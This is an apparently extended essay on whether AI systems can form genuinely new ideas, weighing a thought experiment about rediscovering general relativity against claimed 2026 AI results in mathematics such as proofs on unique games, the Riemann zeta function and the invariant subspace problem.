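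Even then, the model would have built on earlier work. Riemann had described curved spaces in 1854, other mathematicians had since worked out how to calculate with them, and Hermann Minkowski had joined space and time into one geometry in 1908. All this work would be in the training data. Einstein relied on it too, after his friend Marcel Grossmann pointed him to the mathematics of curved spaces in 1912. The new step was to treat gravity as the curvature of spacetime. This seems to be what premise 1 describes, since flat spacetime becomes a special case of something more general. If a machine took that step unaided, a defender of the argument who called it recombination would have to say the same of Einstein's step.

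In practice, leaks of later knowledge would be a serious problem. A scanned book from 1905 may have a preface from 1950, and a library may have the wrong date for a journal. One misfiled textbook could give the answer away. Examiners could ask the model about events it shouldn't know of, such as the sinking of the *Titanic* in 1912, but passing that check wouldn't prove that its training data contained no later physics. The wording of the question can also reveal too much. "Find a theory of gravity in which spacetime is curved" gives away most of the discovery, and even "find a new theory of gravity" reveals where to look. Examiners could reduce this problem by asking about many open questions of 1911, including some that the evidence of the time could not settle.

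Some models trained only on old texts already exist. Researchers in Zurich and Cologne trained a family of models called Ranke-4B on dated historical documents, with the earliest cut-off in 1913, for use in studying the past. Each model has 4 billion weights and learned from about 80 billion tokens, or short pieces of text, whereas leading models learn from trillions. If one of them failed to find general relativity, the most likely explanation would be that the model is weak. Too little text from before 1911 may survive to train a strong model by current methods, although a system could also learn by practising mathematics and playing games.

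Human success was also extremely rare. Thousands of physicists had access to the same knowledge in 1911, but only Einstein produced general relativity. David Hilbert reached its central equations at about the same time, but after hearing Einstein lecture on the problem. Gunnar Nordström, a capable physicist who worked on gravity in the same years, published a theory that got Mercury's orbit wrong. Since almost every physicist failed, a machine's failure would show only that it could not match Einstein, which is not what the argument from abstraction claims. Success would be far more informative, because a single clean one would refute the claim that no machine can produce such a result.

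### Whether anyone could set a test for transformation

Franceschelli and Musolesi (April 2026) argue in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* that agents can combine and explore but do not yet transform. In their view, an agent chooses each action by having a language model predict a likely continuation of the text so far, so it stays within the understanding of the subject that it learned from people, unless further training has moved it away. Agents can write new tools for themselves, but the same model writes those tools. They also hold that language models can derive theorems from given premises but cannot form original premises from experience.

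This describes a single step better than a long series of them. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each of which had a one in ten chance given the steps before it. No single step is surprising, but the whole sequence had a one in ten billion chance. What is likely also depends on what the agent has just found out. A chemist is unlikely to think of a ring of carbon atoms until she finds that every open chain fails because it has ends. An improbable sequence can be worthless, so the agent also has to judge its progress. Franceschelli and Musolesi agree that agents can now evaluate their own output and try again.

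The exception for further training also matters, because developers train current models extensively by rewarding successful results, which can favour solutions that people would not have written. The ARC-AGI-3 results, most of which came after April, count against the claim about premises. Players of those games are given no rules and have to infer them from what they observe. Franceschelli and Musolesi could fairly reply that a designer wrote those rules, whereas they mean laws that nobody had thought of.

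They also doubt that anyone can test for transformation systematically. They discuss the experiment with lines and planes as a possible model, but point out that whoever sets such a test must first think of the larger space, which is already the creative part. They suggest we may have to wait for an agent to do something like invent a new programming paradigm, start an unprecedented artistic style or derive a new non-Euclidean geometry.

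That is reasonable, and it applies equally to people, since nobody could have tested Bolyai on hyperbolic geometry before it existed. But it may mean that no result ever counts. When GPT-5.2 helped to find a new formula in theoretical physics, Franceschelli and Musolesi classed the work as extrapolation because the model had generalised a pattern from simpler cases. They may well be right about that formula, but anyone looking back at a discovery, including Riemann's, can find earlier ideas that led to it.

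To guard against this, critics could agree on the criteria before they see the result. They might require that the work drop or generalise a constraint specialists had relied on, that a search of earlier writing not find the same change, and that other people then use the work to do things they could not do before. Experts could apply these criteria to a mixture of human and machine discoveries with the names removed. If they classed some of the machine discoveries with the human ones they call transformational, the claim that agents only combine and explore would be false. It would be hard to find enough machine discoveries that experts don't already recognise, and the last criterion may take years to apply.

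Franceschelli and Musolesi think agents also lack motives of their own, intentions, and the ability to learn continually from experience. Even a clear result from a blind comparison of products would not settle this, because it would concern only what agents produce. Their claim about transformation, however, applies to present systems, and they expect that many current limits could disappear in the coming years. Mathematics is the most obvious place to look for counterexamples, because AI produced many new proofs in 2026 and experts can examine every step.

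## What AI proofs in mathematics show about new ideas

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. OpenAI also published complete proofs in the proof-checking language Lean for 42% of the 372.

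A typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at between $100 and $1,000. That is far too little computing for the model to have found the proofs by trying arguments blindly. But OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, along with condensed summaries of what the model had tried. We therefore know much less about how the model found the proofs than about the proofs themselves, and the argument from abstraction is about how they were found.

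People had posed all these problems and had built Lean and most of the definitions its proofs rely on. If the proofs contain new ideas, those ideas must lie in the steps between the question and the answer.

### A new code for unique games

One of the 372 problems was the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. As Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains, the conjecture is roughly that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is enough. Suppose *x*, *y* and *z* can each be 0, 1 or 2, and counting wraps around, so that one more than 2 is 0. The constraints might be that *y* is one more than *x*, *z* is one more than *y*, and *x* is one more than *z*. The values 0, 1 and 2 satisfy all three. If *x* must instead be two more than *z*, we can satisfy only two of the three constraints.

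The constraints are "unique" because the value of one unknown fixes the value of the other. This makes it easy to tell whether all the constraints can hold, since we can choose a value for *x* and see what follows. But according to the conjecture, if there are enough possible values, it is NP-hard to tell systems in which 99% of the constraints can hold from systems in which at most 1% can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

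To prove that a task is this hard, researchers take a problem they already know to be hard and translate it into the new form. They usually replace each unknown with a long block of yes-or-no answers, and a code specifies which block stands for which value. In the "long code", the block lists, for every possible group of values, whether the value belongs to that group. Here it is for three values:

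| Value | No values | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | All values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

Any two rows differ in half the columns, so a few errors cannot turn one value into another. The code also allows a "noise test" that reads only two answers from a block. The test picks a group at random, gives each value a 1% chance of joining or leaving it, and checks whether the block gives the same answer for the old and new groups. If the block encodes a value, the answer changes only when that value joins or leaves, so the block fails 1% of the time. Suppose instead that the block encodes no single value, and its answer is yes whenever a group contains more than half of the values. With a great many values, this block fails about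 6% of the time. A block whose answer is always yes would never fail, but a further rule excludes it by requiring opposite answers for opposite groups. A block that rarely fails must therefore depend heavily on a few particular values, and the researchers can work out which.

The disadvantage of the long code is its length, because 100 values need 2¹⁰⁰ answers, or about 10³⁰. The "short code" keeps only some of the questions. Much of the work on such problems is finding a code that is compact enough and still has a good test.

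Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for many years, looked at OpenAI's paper on the night of its release. Her husband, Aaronson, quotes her text messages about it in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She described the construction as recursive and as "some alien craziness", different from both the long code and the short code. She also found the paper horribly written. She still thought there might be a proof using the half-space code, which she considers natural.

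The new idea is therefore the code. The plan of using a code with a noise test was old, and human experts had just followed it too. Dor Minzer and two doctoral students, Fei Yumiao and Wang Shuo, had used a new code to prove a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 games conjecture. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), Minzer had been working on related problems for seven years, and they rushed out a 95-page paper in September after hearing rumours of OpenAI's result. If their code was a new idea, the model's code seems to be one too.

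### Two methods made compatible

Another of the October papers is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter are complex numbers with a real part between 0 and 1. In 1859 Riemann conjectured that the real part is always exactly ½. Until 2026 nobody could rule out zeros in this strip except in a sliver along each edge, which gets narrower farther along the strip. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above ⅞ or, by symmetry, below ⅛.

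There are about 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰. If we ignore slowly growing factors, the new theorem implies that the standard estimate of this number is off by at most about 10³⁵, whereas Riemann's conjecture implies an error of at most about 10²⁰.

The paper presents its contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible. It also proves a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers are left after removing those with certain factors. Leech and colleagues quote one reader who judged its originality to be "nothing much". They also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called it a strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving Riemann's conjecture.

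This proof is recombination in a fairly ordinary sense, but the hard part was finding a way to make two methods that experts already knew work together. Other people also started using the result quickly. Four more papers in the same release cite it, and a separate follow-up appeared within days. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

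### A substitute for multiplicity

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. The proof adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 for a related problem about equations over finite number systems.

Stepanov's method relies on the familiar fact that a polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 zeros, where a zero of multiplicity 3 counts three times. So if the polynomial has a zero of multiplicity 3 at every solution of some equation, the equation has at most four solutions. To show that an equation could not have many solutions, Stepanov built functions with zeros of high multiplicity at every solution.

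We find the multiplicity of a zero by differentiating the function, but there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers. The new proof instead uses a long chain of "theta lifts", which are known operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift takes the place of an extra order of multiplicity. Alpöge had chosen the analogy with Stepanov after getting it to work in a simpler setting. He credits Claude with proposing the length of the chain, which is about √*X* lifts for primes up to *X*.

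In Gentner's terms, this is a mapping between two structures, but one part, multiplicity, had no counterpart, so somebody had to build one. A person and a model did this together, so the proof is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone than the October results are. Alpöge had recognised one of OpenAI's AI proofs as Stepanov's method without multiplicity, so OpenAI's model may have contributed to an idea that another company's model helped to complete.

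The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that in the next ten days, a team at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite it in about 300,000 lines, and the company Axiom extended the method to whole families of number systems, assuming that three published theorems are correct. Explaining the proof has been slower. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide written with three AI models, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms. The guide does not yet prove any of them outright, although the Lean proof is complete.

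### An operator made of blocks

In December 2026 Anthropic released a paper by an internal Claude model on the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space in a linear way. One example takes an infinite list of numbers, shifts every number one place to the right and puts a 0 in front. If the list already began with 0, the new list does too. The lists that begin with 0 therefore form an "invariant subspace", a smaller space that the operator never leads out of. For decades mathematicians had asked whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles, has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. ("Closed" means that the subspace includes all its limits.)

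Claude proved that the answer to the invariant subspace problem on ℓ² is no. It built an operator from small shifting blocks, stacked and coupled so that the operator maps no closed subspace into itself except zero and the whole space. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem on ℓ²* (2026) reports that three separate proof checkers accepted the Lean version, which is only 3,753 lines long. Per Enflo and Charles Read had built such operators in the 1980s, but on more general spaces that need not have angles. The goal and the type of object were therefore familiar, but the coupled blocks were new. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published an explanation of the construction for human readers. It is too early to say whether anyone will use the blocks for something else.

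### Combining and inventing

Bill Gasarch, who has studied the theory of computation for decades, doubts that such results contain new ideas. In his blog post *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026), he agrees that AI is combining known ideas, but says that this is not a problem. He thinks current language models probably can't come up with new ideas, although they may help to design something that can. He is joking when he says that AI merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly, whereas most mathematicians have new ideas and write them up well, so he isn't suggesting that people usually do better.

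Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which describes a set of unsolved problems for testing AI, took a similar view before the October release. It said that AI had made progress using existing techniques, often in creative and unexpected ways. It gave the example of an AI model that disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. The disproof used deep results from number theory, which had not been used in that part of mathematics before.

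Gasarch and Moshkovitz disagree less than they seem to. A code made of known mathematical operations can still be unlike any earlier code. Whether we call it a combination depends mostly on how large we take the units to be, as it did with Darwin's book.

Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, proposes a different limit on AI. On this view, current systems can search for an object when the problem already says what type of object to look for, but cannot invent a new type. Turing, for instance, first had to treat a clerk following rules as something that mathematics could define, rather than search a list of possible definitions of computation. As evidence, Gangloff notes that AI systems searching on their own had mostly found examples and counterexamples. That pattern has looked weaker since October.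 Only 21% of OpenAI's results are counterexamples, and Leech and colleagues describe most as general proofs.

By Gangloff's standard, the new code and the operator made of blocks are both new members of old types. Gangloff calls the claim a bet that would be lost once a system proposed a new category of object that later proved valuable. But the standard also depends on how broadly a type is defined. Hyperbolic geometry was a new type of geometry, and Gangloff counts it as a new kind of object, but it was also a new member of an old type, the set of axioms. The use of theta lifts as a substitute for multiplicity could be described either way.

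Gangloff also proposes a more practical criterion. A new concept is usually short and lets people prove things they could not prove before, while a new counterexample is usually long and of little use elsewhere. So far, the zero-free strip and the proof of Riemann's hypothesis have been fairly useful elsewhere, but they are long. Applying this criterion properly will take years, as it does for human ideas.

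Another October result is closer to dropping an assumption. Since 1970 mathematicians have known that no program can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers by addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. They did not know whether a program could do this for solutions in fractions. The obvious plan was to find a formula of a certain kind that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody had managed it. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's 62-page proof that no such program exists avoids defining the whole numbers. Giving up a plan is less radical than giving up an axiom, but it is the kind of step people are supposed to take when they are stuck in a system.

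### Elliptic curves

In other cases, AI has clearly only extended a human technique. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. One solution is *x* = 3, *y* = 5. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at *x* = 1.29, *y* = 0.383, which is another solution in fractions. We can get every other solution in fractions from the first by drawing more lines and reflecting points across the horizontal axis. This curve has rank 1 because it needs only one starting solution. Curves of higher rank need more starting solutions and are very hard to find.

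Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026, in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, that AI-assisted searches had raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 since August. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. This case fits Gasarch's view well, but it is weak evidence about what AI cannot do. In a race for a record, it makes sense to push the best existing method further, and Elkies's approach had also produced the human records of 28 and 29. It would be more revealing to see how an AI system approached a question that the method cannot answer, such as whether ranks have any limit.

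### Theorems about what a technique cannot do

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a whole class of techniques will never solve a given problem. Gasarch discusses these "barrier" results as a sign that a problem requires new techniques. They could also provide an objective test of whether an AI has gone outside an existing system. If a theorem shows that no argument of a certain class can solve a problem, and a model solves it anyway, the model's argument is outside that class, whatever size of unit we choose.

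Hyperbolic geometry provides the oldest example. Since it keeps all of Euclid's other axioms, nobody can prove the parallel postulate from them.

Gasarch's example is the question of whether P equals NP, that is, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay considered computers with an imaginary device, called an oracle, that instantly answers certain questions. They found one oracle with which P equals NP and another with which it does not. An argument that works the same way with any oracle therefore cannot settle whether P equals NP.

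We can apply the test to an AI result on matrix multiplication. The number of steps needed to multiply two matrices grows as a power of their size. With the textbook method the power is 3, so doubling the size takes eight times as many steps. For decades, nearly every improvement came from analyzing a construction by Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd in more detail, which brought the power down to about 2.37. In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that a wide class of such methods could never get below 2.3078. One of OpenAI's October papers reaches 2.25, which is below that limit, so its method must be outside the class. Aaronson says that it uses a completely different approach.

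The test applies only when a result beats the limit proved for a class of methods. Josh Alman later proved that an even wider class of methods based on the same construction cannot get below about 2.168. The new method only reaches 2.25, so we can't tell from his theorem whether it belongs to that class.

A barrier theorem shows that solving a problem requires a method outside a particular class, but that method may already exist. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that nobody can divide every angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler. Two marks on the ruler make it possible, and that method, usually credited to Archimedes, is some two thousand years older than Wantzel's theorem.

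The test also cannot be applied to most problems, because nobody has proved a barrier theorem about them. Many mathematicians say informally in their papers that their methods go no further, but they may simply not have seen how to continue. Gasarch thinks ten years of failure by AI would probably not show that known techniques are insufficient, because AI may still have missed connections between distant parts of mathematics, and companies may lose interest in the problem.

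Unique games would be a good case for applying the test more carefully. Moshkovitz complained, among other things, that the paper relies on earlier work without discussing why this is possible "despite impossibility results". Since a computer has checked the proof, it must violate some assumption behind each impossibility theorem that seems to rule it out. Identifying those assumptions would explain what is new in the code much more exactly than the word "alien" does.

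### The first proof and the right proof

Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, is more concerned with what happens to a proof after it is found than with whether it is original. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes five stages in solving a problem: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and making it part of the standard theory. In the last stage, a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof", and mathematicians state it in its natural generality and connect it with related results. Tao considers this stage the most valuable and the one AI tools can do least to speed up.

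By 1824 Niels Henrik Abel had proved that no general formula solves equations of degree five using only arithmetic and roots. Some of these equations can still be solved this way. One solution of *x*⁵ − 2 = 0 is the fifth root of 2, but *x*⁵ − *x* − 1 = 0 has no solution of this kind. Abel's theorem does not explain why some can be solved and others cannot. Évariste Galois later associated each equation with a group of rearrangements of its solutions, and the structure of the group determines whether the equation can be solved this way. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) contrasts Abel's original proof, which mathematicians have largely forgotten, with Galois's framework, which transformed algebra.

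The contrast matters for premise 1 because the higher-level abstraction came after the first proof. Most of the 2026 results seem to be at Abel's stage. McBurnett reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge himself thinks the lesson is that we still lack the right concepts.

An experiment suggests that AI proofs may tend to lack intermediate concepts. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked three models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* in order, citing only definitions, axioms and earlier propositions. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% in the human proofs in a standard English edition. When the models cited earlier propositions, they tended to choose ones further back than the human proofs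 did. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up".

DreamCoder did roughly the opposite when it built each new function on the last one. But much of the gap may come from how explicit the proofs are. About two-thirds of the proofs by Claude Opus 4.6, the model studied most closely, followed the same path as the human proof but at a different level of detail, for example by citing an axiom that the human text takes for granted. The human proofs also all came from a single book. And the models had to work with Euclid's propositions as they stood, so they could not add a useful concept of their own.

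Finding the right proof isn't purely human work either. Claude helped to make the proof of the Riemann hypothesis 58 times shorter, although a shorter proof is not necessarily the right one. Tao says AI tools often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the interesting ones, but his working assumptions imply that they will improve considerably. His better reason for thinking the last stage will stay slow is that it requires broad agreement among mathematicians. This concerns how mathematicians accept ideas, so it doesn't show that a model couldn't find the concept they eventually adopt.

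### Theories and questions

Solving problems is only part of mathematics. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject, signed an open letter that called problem-solving a means to conceptual understanding. Tao says that building theories is at least as important as solving problems and needs a separate analysis. Many people hope that building theories and deciding which questions are worth asking will remain human work.

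The October release provides almost no evidence about whether AI can pose good problems, because OpenAI gave its model problems that people had already posed. A fair test would mix questions and definitions proposed by models with those of human experts, then measure years later which ones mathematicians had taken up. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT, whom McBurnett quotes, expect AI to help "by enlarging the space in which new questions can be asked".

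Gangloff mentions the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who has found that AI models search more widely than any mathematician but are worse at judging which paths to give up. If that is right, models may be especially weak at choosing questions, where a bad choice can waste years and no checker can detect the mistake. But Gowers was judging the models available in August 2026, before OpenAI released its results.

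### How far mathematics speaks for art and science

The verifier gap is much wider in most of science than in mathematics. A model that can invent a strange new code could probably also invent a strange new theory of gravity, but Lean could confirm only that the theory's consequences follow from its assumptions. Somebody would still have to compare those consequences with observations. This takes longer than checking a proof, although sometimes the observations already exist, as those of Mercury's orbit did in 1911.

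Art has no equivalent of the proof checker. Moshkovitz first reacted to the new code much as many listeners reacted to Schoenberg. The code seemed bizarre, badly explained and less natural than she had hoped. But she could know that it worked without liking or even understanding it. If a model composed music that struck every expert as alien craziness, they would have no such assurance, and they might need a long time to find out whether it was a new kind of beauty or what Kant called original nonsense.
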